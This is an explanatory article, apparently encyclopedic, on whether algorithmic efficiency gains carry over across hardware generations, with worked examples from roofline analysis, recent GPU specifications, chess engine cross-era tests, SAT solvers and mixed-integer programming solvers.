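# Whether algorithmic efficiency gains persist across hardware generations

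## What it means for an algorithmic gain to carry over to new hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computation. A better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer resources, and the factor by which it cuts those resources is its *algorithmic efficiency gain*. A gain measured on one generation of hardware may be larger, smaller or absent on the next. This problem arises with chess engines, solvers for logic and optimisation problems, programs that learn to play games or control simulated robots, and language models. It also matters for forecasts of AI capabilities. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of these forecasts assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency, regardless of the amount of computation.

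The size of an algorithmic gain depends on which resource is measured. A researcher can count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or measure *wall-clock time*, which is how long the program takes to run on a stated machine. She can also calculate the cost in money, which depends on the price of the machine as well as the hours used. If the program learns from experience, she can measure its *sample efficiency* by counting how many game frames or simulator steps it needs. These measures can easily give different results. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the main calculations inside a language model, cuts running time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Counting only FLOP would therefore show no gain. And a method that halves the FLOP but runs only on chips that cost twice as much per operation saves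 no money.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually count *training compute*, the total FLOP used to train an AI model. They measure progress by the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute an old method needs for a given result divided by the compute a new method needs for the same result. Earlier work mostly treated this gain as a single multiplier, but Gundlach and colleagues make it a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a result with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if f(C) is 4 when C is 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one.

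If f(C) is constant, a single multiplier describes the gain at every scale. If f(C) changes with C, the gain is *scale-dependent*, and a figure from a small experiment can mislead about a large one. The paper raises the possibility that some methods do worse than their predecessors at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory with a small budget would discard such methods. f(C) can also have no finite value at some scales, because the old method has stopped improving and no amount of compute would let it match the new one.

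The measured gain also depends on the *reference algorithm*, the older method that serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Each model in the series uses more compute than the one before, and all of them have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on any given word. Every model has a gain of about 2 over an ordinary Transformer, so measured progress across the series is zero. But if the same models are compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network whose disadvantage widens with compute, the gain grows by about 63% a year. The 63% is extrapolated from small experiments, but the choice of reference algorithm would still matter if the number were different.

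### More computation, and a different balance

New hardware can affect a gain in two ways. The simpler is that newer machines supply more computation for the same money or time, so developers run their methods at a larger C. This raises or lowers the gain f(C), unless the gain is constant across scales.

New hardware can also alter a gain by changing the balance between a chip's capabilities, since it rarely improves them all by the same factor. Arithmetic may become four times as fast while memory becomes twice as fast and links to other chips hardly improve. The chip may also reach its higher speed by doing more operations at once, which helps only methods with many independent operations. If each step has to wait for the one before, much of the chip stands idle. A method still needs the same number of FLOP, but the time each operation takes changes, and it can change by different amounts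 for the old method and the new one.

An experiment that varies FLOP on one kind of chip tests only the effect of the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight V100 graphics processing units (GPUs), with Transformers of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They estimated FLOP with a software profiler and compared methods on that count. Their results are evidence about the shape of f(C). The experiments were not designed to test whether the same saving in hours would appear on a chip with slower memory relative to its arithmetic.

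### The roofline model

Engineers have a simple tool for reasoning about balance. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, start from the fact that a program can run no faster than the processor can calculate, and no faster than memory can deliver the data:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

*Operational intensity* is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula is a line that rises and then goes flat, which gives the roofline model its name. Programs under the rising part are *memory-bound*, so faster arithmetic does not make them faster. Programs under the flat part are *compute-bound*. The two parts meet at the *ridge point*, the lowest intensity at which a program can use the chip's full arithmetic speed.

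The paper's example is a real change of generation, from AMD's Opteron X2 to the Opteron X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of the X2, but it used the same socket and had the same memory bandwidth. The ridge point therefore moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. By the paper's figures, multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector takes 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte, so under this model the X4's extra arithmetic speed would not speed this up. A three-dimensional Fourier transform, at 1.09 to 1.64 operations per byte, could run faster, but by well under a factor of two.

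For comparing algorithms it is handier to put the model in terms of time:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The larger term is a lower bound on running time, and a program comes close to it when the chip calculates and moves data simultaneously. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, also gives the sum of the two terms as an upper bound, for the case with no overlap. The bounds differ by at most a factor of two. Real programs also have overheads that neither term covers, and according to the textbook, NVIDIA's H100 usually reaches at most 80–85% of its advertised arithmetic speed.

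In an invented case where computation and data movement overlap perfectly, an old method needs 400 trillion operations and moves 1 terabyte (TB) of data. A new method reaches the same result with 100 trillion operations but moves 2 TB. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Old method | New method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TFLOP/s, 1 TB/s | 4 s | 2 s | 2× |
| 400 TFLOP/s, 2 TB/s | 1 s | 1 s | none |
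| 100 TFLOP/s, 2 TB/s | 4 s | 1 s | 4× |

A change of hardware can increase or remove the time an algorithm saves, even when its saving in operations stays the same. On the chip with 100 TFLOP/s and 1 TB/s of bandwidth, the old method takes 4 seconds, limited by arithmetic, and the new one takes 2 seconds, limited by memory traffic. The chip with 400 TFLOP/s and 2 TB/s makes the old method four times as fast but the new one only twice as fast, so both take 1 second. The new method still needs only a quarter of the operations, but it no longer saves any time. If only the bandwidth doubles, as in the last row, the new method is four times as fast as the old one, matching its saving in operations.

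The number of bytes is not quite a fixed property of the algorithm either. Williams and colleagues point out that caches, the small fast memories on the processor, filter the traffic to main memory. Rewriting code to use the cache better raises operational intensity without changing the arithmetic.

### Which way the balance has moved on recent chips

NVIDIA's specifications for its data-centre GPUs suggest that arithmetic speed does not always grow faster than memory speed. Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats, so the comparison has to stay within one format. BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits, is a common choice. The comparison also has to account for sparsity, because NVIDIA often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which a program can reach only if its data contain zeros in a prescribed pattern. The H100 figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s on NVIDIA's product page is a speed with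 sparsity, and a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet for the chip gives half as much without it.

The B200 arithmetic speeds below come from NVIDIA's page for its eight-GPU systems, divided by eight and halved to exclude the speedup from sparsity. The B200 memory bandwidth comes from NVIDIA's technical documentation. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, which marks them as preliminary. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

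| GPU | BF16 arithmetic, TFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | BF16 operations per byte | FP8 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 990 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 182 | 795 |

In BF16, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth falls slightly from the H100 to the B200 and then sharply with Rubin. In FP8, an 8-bit format, the ratio also falls slightly at first, but then jumps with Rubin. So the direction of the change depends on the format the program uses. The B300, a later version of the B200, has the same bandwidth as the B200 and the same speed in each format.

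The new method in this invented example needs a quarter as many operations as the old one on every chip and in both number formats, but in BF16 it is faster only on Rubin. It takes 0.60 seconds against the old method's 0.40 on the H100, 0.25 against 0.18 on the B200, and 0.09 against 0.10 on Rubin. If both methods switch to FP8 and this halves their memory traffic, the new method takes twice as long as the old one on Rubin.

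How much this matters depends on the calculation. How To Scale Your Model analyzes the multiplication of large matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Its intensity in BF16 is roughly the number of tokens (word fragments) the chip processes together in a batch, so on an H100 a batch of about 300 tokens or more is compute-bound. Large training batches are well above that size. The dot product of two vectors has an intensity of only half an operation per byte, whatever their length, and no plausible chip will make it compute-bound.

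The same calculation applies to links between chips, with network bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. The speed of NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, doubled from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 1.8 TB/s on the B200 and doubles again to 3.6 TB/s on Rubin. That growth roughly matches the growth in BF16 arithmetic speed but is well behind the growth in FP8. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to the company's own AI chips, warns that adding chips also adds communication, until the model spends longer communicating than computing. It says that in research, a 20% gain on benchmarks is therefore irrelevant if it comes with a 20% loss of roofline efficiency.

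### When the program has to gather its own experience

Reinforcement learning adds another cost that hardware can change. Here an *agent*, the program that learns, acts in an *environment* such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings. The environment responds to each action with a new situation and a reward. One action and its response make a step. From time to time the learning algorithm uses the accumulated experience to adjust the agent's parameters, which is an update. If the two kinds of work alternate, then

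time = steps × cost per step + updates × cost per update

Many algorithmic advances in this field save steps by learning more from each one, often with extra updates. Whether that is a good trade depends on the two prices. Suppose an older method needs 100 million steps and 1 million updates, and a newer one needs 10 million of each. At one millisecond per step and per update, the older method takes 101,000 seconds and the newer one 20,000. Then a new machine makes simulation a hundred times cheaper and updates only twice as cheap. The older method now takes 1,500 seconds and the newer one 5,100. The newer method is still ten times better in sample efficiency, and anyone with the new machine should use the older one. With a physical robot, whose steps no chip can hurry, the answer would be different again. (Where simulation and updates run side by side on separate hardware, the slower of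 the two sets the pace and the sum overstates the time.)

### The cross-era test

The most direct way to find out whether a gain carries over is a *cross-era test*, which means running the old and new programs each on both old and new hardware. Chess suits the test well because programs written decades apart can play each other.

The test can be run in two directions. The first measures how little of the old machine the new program needs to match the old program. The second measures how much new hardware the old program needs to match the new program at its best. The results agree if f(C) is constant, but they can differ widely if the gain depends on scale, because they correspond to different values of C.

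In a hypothetical case, the gain equals the cube root of C, the compute the old program needs. The old machine supplies 1,000 units of compute in the time allowed, and the new program matches the old one's result with 100, a tenfold gain. The new machine supplies 10,000 units. If the new program uses them all, the old program would need a million to match its result, a hundredfold gain. Both figures are correct. The tenfold figure measures progress at the old machine's compute budget, while the hundredfold figure also includes the new program's better use of large budgets. If the old program's results level off below the new program's, the second figure is infinite.

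Real machines differ in ways that f(C) leaves out. A modern program may need more memory than the old computer had, or processor instructions that did not yet exist. An old program may use only one core of a modern chip. For convenience, experimenters often simulate the old machine by giving a program less time, or fewer operations, on a modern one. This reproduces the old quantity of computation but keeps the modern machine's balance between processor and memory speed, its caches and usually its amount of memory. A new program that does well under these limits might still have run very slowly on the real old machine, or failed to load.

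## Chess engines run on older and newer computers

A chess program, or *engine*, chooses its move by looking ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a set depth. It scores the positions there, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The positions form a tree, and programmers call each one a *node*. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so each extra level makes the tree about 35 times larger.

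*Alpha-beta pruning* skips the parts of the tree that cannot change the engine's choice of move. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for the opponent. The second move is already worse, so the engine can skip the thirty or so other replies. Pruning saves the most when the engine tries the best move first in every position. With b moves per position and an even depth d, a full search visits b^d end positions, while alpha-beta in this best case visits 2b^(d/2) − 1.

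| Depth | Full search | Alpha-beta, best case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18× |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 613× |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | about 21,400× |

Alpha-beta's gain is scale-dependent. If a full search visits C positions, alpha-beta visits about 2√C at best, so the gain f(C) is roughly √C/2. A faster computer searches deeper, so the same code reduces the work by a larger factor. Real engines save less than the best case because they sometimes guess the best move wrongly, but they seem to come fairly close. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that an engine needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. It would need about 5.9 times (√35) in the best case and 35 times with a full search.

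### Two matches to separate three causes

Programmers measure an engine's strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated 100 Elo higher should take about 64% of the game points, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. Engines have gained Elo for decades, while both the programs and the computers improved.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wrote that public rating lists make it easy to separate the first two causes but not to measure the third, and he offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate them all.

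He proposed playing the old and new engines against each other twice, first on the old engine's hardware and then on the new engine's. In his illustration, the new software is worth a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second, and the difference comes from its adaptation to bigger computers.

Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine, and a recent champion version of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, as the new one. For the match on old hardware, he would have accepted any modern engine that plays well on tiny computers. He wanted to limit the new engine to the old machine's memory and to exclude opening books and endgame tables if making them had taken more computing than anyone could have afforded at the time. He thought the match on old hardware would still understate software progress to the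 extent that programmers had stopped trying to write good engines for slow machines.

### Stockfish on the machines of the 1990s

Hippke (2020) had already done much of the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested how well Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would play on old computers. ("Hardware overhang" means that the computers are good enough for some feat but the algorithms are not.) Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8 and slower versions of itself, and included several older engines to fix the rating scale. He slowed the engine down by limiting the number of positions it could search, then used old benchmarks to work out which processor, and so which year, each limit corresponded to. He put the error in compute at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%.

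In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. In his follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he estimated that it would have played at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC processor at the time of the Deep Blue match. He estimated that the newer algorithms' advantage peaked at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on the slowest machines, and on a 386, the generation before the 486, no algorithm can do very much.

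Nobody in this experiment ran Stockfish on a real 486. The comparison with Kasparov also depends on engine and human ratings sharing a scale, although engines and humans seldom play each other. And Hippke kept the amount of memory constant, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines. An engine uses memory mainly for its *hash table*, where it stores positions it has already analysed in case another order of moves leads back to them. A slow machine fills this table slowly. In Hippke's benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched about 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8. At that rate it would search 1.1 million positions in three minutes, and storing them at roughly ten bytes each would take 11 megabytes. Many home computers of the time had little more memory than that. But table size appears to have little effect on strength, since Hippke reported that changing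 it moves Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Fast machines and long games need larger tables. The Stockfish developers' FAQ recommends 16 megabytes for games of ten seconds a side and 192 for games of three minutes.

### The old engine on new hardware

For the second match, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke wanted to use Fritz from 1997, but the early versions cannot communicate with today's testing software. He instead ran Rebel 6, from a series of engines that had been among the strongest of their time, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

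This result gives only a minimum for the gap, since a player who never scores could be 1,200 points behind or 3,000. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 below Stockfish 13. Even at that gap, the standard formula predicts that Rebel would score only 1.5 points in 1,000 games, which would mean a draw about every 333 games. Hippke expected one in 2,199, which does not fit the formula. He would have needed a very long match to see a draw at either rate, and he was on holiday without a powerful computer.

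One comparison looked at two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The comparison also used a good processor costing less than $1,000 from each year. The older one searched 10 million positions a second and the newer one 78 million, a factor of about 8. Stockfish 3 on the 2021 processor would therefore still have fallen well short of Stockfish 13 on the 2013 processor.

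Hippke also expressed the comparison in Elo. Eight times the compute made Stockfish 3 stronger by 189 points. In the developers' self-play tests, where new versions play old ones, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3. On the CCRL list, an independent ranking of many engines, the difference was only 379. The extra compute therefore closed 30% of the gap measured by self-play and 50% of the gap on the CCRL list. Self-play tends to exaggerate gains, probably because two versions of an engine evaluate positions similarly, so the one that searches slightly deeper can exploit what the other misses.

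Both rating gaps compare the two versions at roughly equal computing power, so they measure only the software gain, and the hardware gain is additional. If the two gains simply add up, hardware accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third, by the CCRL figure and 23% by the developers' figure. Hippke's conclusion that compute explains 30–50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms the rest therefore does not quite follow from these figures.

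The Elo figures also fit badly with the compute figures. Factors of 32 and 8 are five and three doublings of compute. If five doublings close the whole gap, and later doublings add no more Elo than earlier ones, the first three should close at least 60% of it. This would put the gap in Hippke's own games at about 315 points at most, lower than on either rating list. The factors of 32 and 8 are safer to use because they do not depend on the choice of rating list.

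Even the 8 slightly overstates the hardware gain, because it counts positions per second with every core busy, and cores that share a search duplicate some of each other's work. The newer processor has 16 cores and the older one has 4. In the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, Uski quotes tests of Stockfish from before it used a neural network. Eight threads gained 179 points over one thread, but a single thread given eight times as long gained 218. A program from the single-core era gains much less from a modern chip than an engine that shares its work well between cores.

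Hippke played only fast games of 30 seconds or less. The 218 points in Uski's post come from a test with eight minutes a side against one minute. That is not far from Hippke's 189, so the extra hardware seems to help about as much in somewhat longer games. There is no similar evidence for the factor of 32, which Hippke assumed would carry over and invited others to check.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

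How much Elo an engine gains from faster hardware depends heavily on how fast the hardware already is. Laskos measured this in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* by having Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of the early 2010s, play itself with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other.

| Positions per move | Games (rounded) | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 5,000 | 303 |
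| 8,000 against 4,000 | 5,000 | 280 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 5,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 5,000 | 208 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 5,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 5,000 | 156 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 2,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 2,000 | 134 |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 2,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 against 1,024,000 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 1,000 | 79 |
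| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 1,000 | 78 |

The first four doublings add a total of 1,028 points, and the last four add 365. With 1,000 games the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the last two rows do not show that the decline has stopped. Laskos fitted a rule of thumb to the data, in which a doubling from N positions per move gains about 18,100 ÷ (ln N)² points. He extrapolated to about 70 points per doubling in games with 4 minutes for 40 moves, 55 with 40 minutes, and 45 with two hours. These figures are all probably somewhat high because Houdini was playing itself. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a separate experiment with more than 110,000 games, also found diminishing gains.

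Because of this decline, a software improvement that adds a fixed number of Elo points has a larger compute-equivalent gain on faster computers. Suppose a new version is 200 points stronger at every speed. At 16,000 positions per move, the old version can catch up by doubling its compute once. At 4 million, it needs at least two and a half doublings, or nearly six times the compute.

Newer engines may also make better use of each doubling. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek (2025) ran similar tests on five versions of Stockfish. The largest gain from any doubling was 100 points for Stockfish 1.31 and 319 for Stockfish 16, the latter at very low position counts. He gave each version a fixed number of positions per move, so the tests don't measure how well it manages its time, and he noted that the work per position had changed by a factor of about two over the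 years. In his data, ratings approach a ceiling near 4,000 Elo because strong engines make so few mistakes that nearly every game ends in a draw. Laskos's extrapolation puts the ceiling at about 4,870 on a different scale.

### Fifty times less compute in 1995

Later in 2021, Christiano used Hippke's curves to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz. He estimated that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. By that standard, hardware progress mattered several times more than software progress. But if the target is the strength of a 2015 engine, he wrote, software looks far more important, because old algorithms basically cannot be scaled up that far.

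Both statements are true because they concern different points on the same curve. The factor of 50 is the value of f(C) at the compute budget of 1995. On a machine that slow, each doubling of compute still adds a lot of Elo, so an old engine can make up for weak software with a moderate amount of extra hardware. Near the strength of 2015, each doubling adds little, so the old engine would need many more doublings to gain the same Elo. The factor stays finite in principle, because even a crude engine could search every game to its end with unlimited time, but no computer could supply that much compute in practice.

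The evidence for the statement about 2015 strength is weaker than the evidence for the factor of 50. Christiano inferred the statement from the shape of the curves, and the only attempt to measure it directly, which used Rebel, produced no number.

The factor of 50 leaves out the computing used to develop the software. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly for this reason, since later versions contain a neural network, which takes a great deal of computing to train, as do programs that learn by playing themselves. But older versions of Stockfish were also improved greatly through large-scale testing. Kominek points out that the developers use what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run the engine on laptops and phones. A programmer in 1995 could have run Stockfish 8 on a desktop computer, if it fitted in memory, but would have struggled to develop it.

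### Dividing the credit

Grace found that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades. Her estimates of how much of this came from hardware were very noisy but consistent with about half.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which has followed engines since the 1980s, is a good example of the noise. Its top rating jumped in 2008, just as the association moved to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system. But a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Ratings on two other lists jumped around then without a hardware change, so Grace concluded that both the new hardware and the new engine contributed. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, this was the only notable break in an otherwise regular trend from 1984 to 2018.

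Robert Hyatt could make a cleaner comparison because he wrote the engine Crafty and had kept its old versions. *Final results* (Hyatt, 2010) compares Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with Crafty 23.4, from 2010, on the same computer and against the same opponents, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version was 360 points stronger. When Hyatt halved the old version's usual time, it lost 76 points, and when he halved it again, it lost about another 89.

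To estimate the hardware gain, Hyatt compared the old version's speed on the two machines. It searched 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium and about 30 million on a six-core processor from 2010. He reduced the second figure to 22.5 million because six cores speed up the search only about 4.5 times. That made the newer machine a little over 1,000 times as fast, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, the hardware added 800 points, roughly two thirds of the total.

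Hyatt himself did not much trust the 800-point figure, although he expected the ratio to hold. He had measured the loss from two halvings of speed and scaled it up to ten. Each halving should lower the rating by more than the last, as it did in his data and in Laskos's, so the true loss from a thousandfold slowdown could well be higher. A larger problem is that Crafty's 1995–96 versions were competitive with the best engines, but by 2010 it was some 200 to 300 points weaker than Rybka. If this difference counts as software progress, the software gain rises to between 560 and 660 points, or 41–45% of the total.

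Hyatt's and Hippke's figures are compatible. Hardware became about 1,000 times faster between 1995 and 2010 but only 8 times faster between 2013 and 2021, so it accounts for a larger share of the improvement in the first period. The split between hardware and software depends on the years measured, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same in the next period.

### Neural networks and the chips that suit them

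For engines that use neural networks, the kind of chip matters as well as the amount of computation it supplies. Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions with a large neural network, which runs far better on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. In Hippke's 2020 tests, it scaled down to slow machines considerably worse than Stockfish 8, especially without a graphics chip. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would reach about 3,000 Elo, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the compute. A larger network might not run on such a machine at all. Hippke found that Leela scaled slightly better than traditional engines when given more compute.

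In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added *NNUE* (efficiently updatable neural network), a small network that runs on ordinary processors. *Stockfish NNUE* explains that because a move changes only a few squares, the engine can adjust the result of the network's large first layer instead of recomputing it. The later layers are small. The network also uses 8-bit and 16-bit whole numbers, which suit *vector instructions*, processor commands that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Without these shortcuts, the network would slow the search far more.

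Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020) shows how much vector instructions affect Stockfish's speed. In August 2020, the developers compiled the engine for different sets of these instructions and measured the speed of each version on the same Intel processor.

| Instructions | Old evaluation, positions/s | NNUE, positions/s | NNUE speed relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Modern" (pre-AVX2) | 2,185,001 | 1,352,469 | 62% |
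| AVX2 | 2,194,006 | 1,611,263 | 73% |
| AVX-512 | 2,216,789 | 1,671,734 | 75% |
| VNNI | 2,207,232 | 1,725,987 | 78% |

NNUE, the newer algorithm, ran 28% faster with the newest instructions than with the oldest set, while the older handwritten evaluation ran 1% faster. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a copy of the Stockfish developers' data, gives the value of a 1% speedup as 2.10 Elo in games of 10 seconds a side and 1.43 in games of a minute. By those figures, a 28% speedup is worth something like 35 to 50 points, a moderate gain in playing strength.

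Old processors can also perform better than they first appear to if someone writes code for them. Next Chess Move's *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets* describes a patch that uses the simpler vector instructions of the 1990s. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, it raised the speed of NNUE from 38,951 to 80,586 positions a second. A cross-era test before the patch would have measured about half the speed on that machine because the code was missing, not because of a limit in the algorithm or the chip. Whether NNUE still beats the handwritten evaluation on a Pentium III is less certain. A poster in *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (2021) says it does, but is reporting someone else's test. The thread also mentions a network file of 47.7 megabytes, which is more than the total memory of many PCs from 1997.

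Stockfish's developers later removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, so the engine now depends completely on the network. They say that Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at about the same quality, even though both versions use NNUE. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, detects which vector instructions a processor has and runs the matching code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1830* (2026) lists a change for processors with VNNI that the developers tested over 184,544 games. The changed version won 516 more games than it lost, an advantage of about one Elo point.

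### How far chess resembles other problems

One commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that chess is a poor model for AI in general. The commenter argued that people chose chess as a benchmark because its progress is easy to measure, and that this progress is easy to measure because it was slow and steady. Engines improved through many small tricks specific to chess, the commenter said, and a field with one large breakthrough would look quite different. Christiano answered that machine learning also advances through a slow accumulation of small tricks. He agreed that domains differ and saw this as a reason to study several of them.

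*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a 2022 study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these domains to computing power. It also finds that steady improvement required exponentially growing computing power. But these percentages do not show whether a software gain changes with the hardware. A test that runs old and new software on both old and new computers can show this, and researchers have run one with solvers for logic problems.

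## Logic and optimisation solvers tested across twenty years of computers

A *SAT solver* looks for true/false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. For example, "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" all hold if A and C are true and B is false. Three variables allow eight combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Solvers of the early 1990s picked a value for a variable, followed its consequences and backtracked when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers added *clause learning*, in which the solver works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a new constraint that rules out that combination.

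Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the kind of cross-era test that Christiano wanted for chess. Their old computer was a real 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 with 1.5 GB of memory, and their new one was a 2019 server with Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB. Both had modern operating systems and compilers. They tested three old and three new solvers, all with clause learning, on 200 problems, and allowed each solver 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem.

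| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. Both groups solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

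The ranking of the solvers changes with the computer. MapleSat19 won a major competition in 2019 and solved the most problems on the new machine, but on the old one, from 1999, it did worse than MiniSat, a 2008 solver that solved 84 problems. Grasp easily beat its two successors on the old machine, but one of them, siege, beat it on the new one. Fichte and colleagues are not sure why MapleSat19 did poorly on the old machine, but they suspect its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

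A single component can also determine whether hardware or algorithms matter more. Fichte and colleagues tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without machine-specific optimisations. His clause-learning solver handled 31 problems on the old computer, while his plain backtracking solver handled only 4 on the new one. When a preprocessor simplified each problem first, the backtracking solver handled 45 on the new computer, and the hardware advantage outweighed the algorithmic one.

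### What the time limit and the problems do to the result

The 900-second limit probably helped the old solvers. If the limit were raised for every solver by a factor equal to the speed difference between the two computers, the new solvers on the old machine could do about as much computation as they did on the new machine in 900 seconds, which was enough to solve 191 problems on average. To keep up, the old solvers on the new machine would have to more than double the 80 problems they solved, and twenty years of hardware improvement had only raised that number from 53 to 80. This ignores differences in memory speed and caches, but the gap is large.

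The choice of problems affected the results in both directions. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because Glucose solved almost all of it on a modern machine in under a second per problem. They also rejected recent competition problems, many of which were too large for the old computer. The new solvers would have scored nothing on those problems on the old machine, so leaving them out helped the software side. Developers had also widely used the chosen 200 problems to tune their solvers, which helped the software side too.

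The set also consists mostly of medium-difficulty problems chosen from competitions in 2009 and 2012, so a solver that becomes fast enough to solve them gains many problems at once. This may partly explain why the new computer raised the average number of problems solved by 97 for the new solvers but only 27 for the old ones. The table shows that hardware and software improvements increased each other's effect, but it can't be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

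### Mixed-integer programming, where many problems became solvable

*Linear programming* means choosing quantities to minimise a cost or maximise a profit when that objective and all the constraints are linear. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each crude oil to buy. *Mixed-integer programming* also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problem much harder. A solver usually ignores this requirement at first. If the answer is 3.4 lorries, it splits the problem into one with at most 3 and one with at least 4, and repeated splits form a search tree, as in chess.

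In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured the gains from hardware and algorithms separately. For hardware, they ran the same old linear programming code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern eight-core Intel i7. The i7 was about 20 times faster on average, but the factor ranged from about 15 to more than 45 across problems, and the advantage halved in one test when other work kept all the cores busy. For algorithms, they ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the i7, taking the best time from each group on each problem. The newer solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Multiplying these figures by the average hardware gain of 20 gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000.

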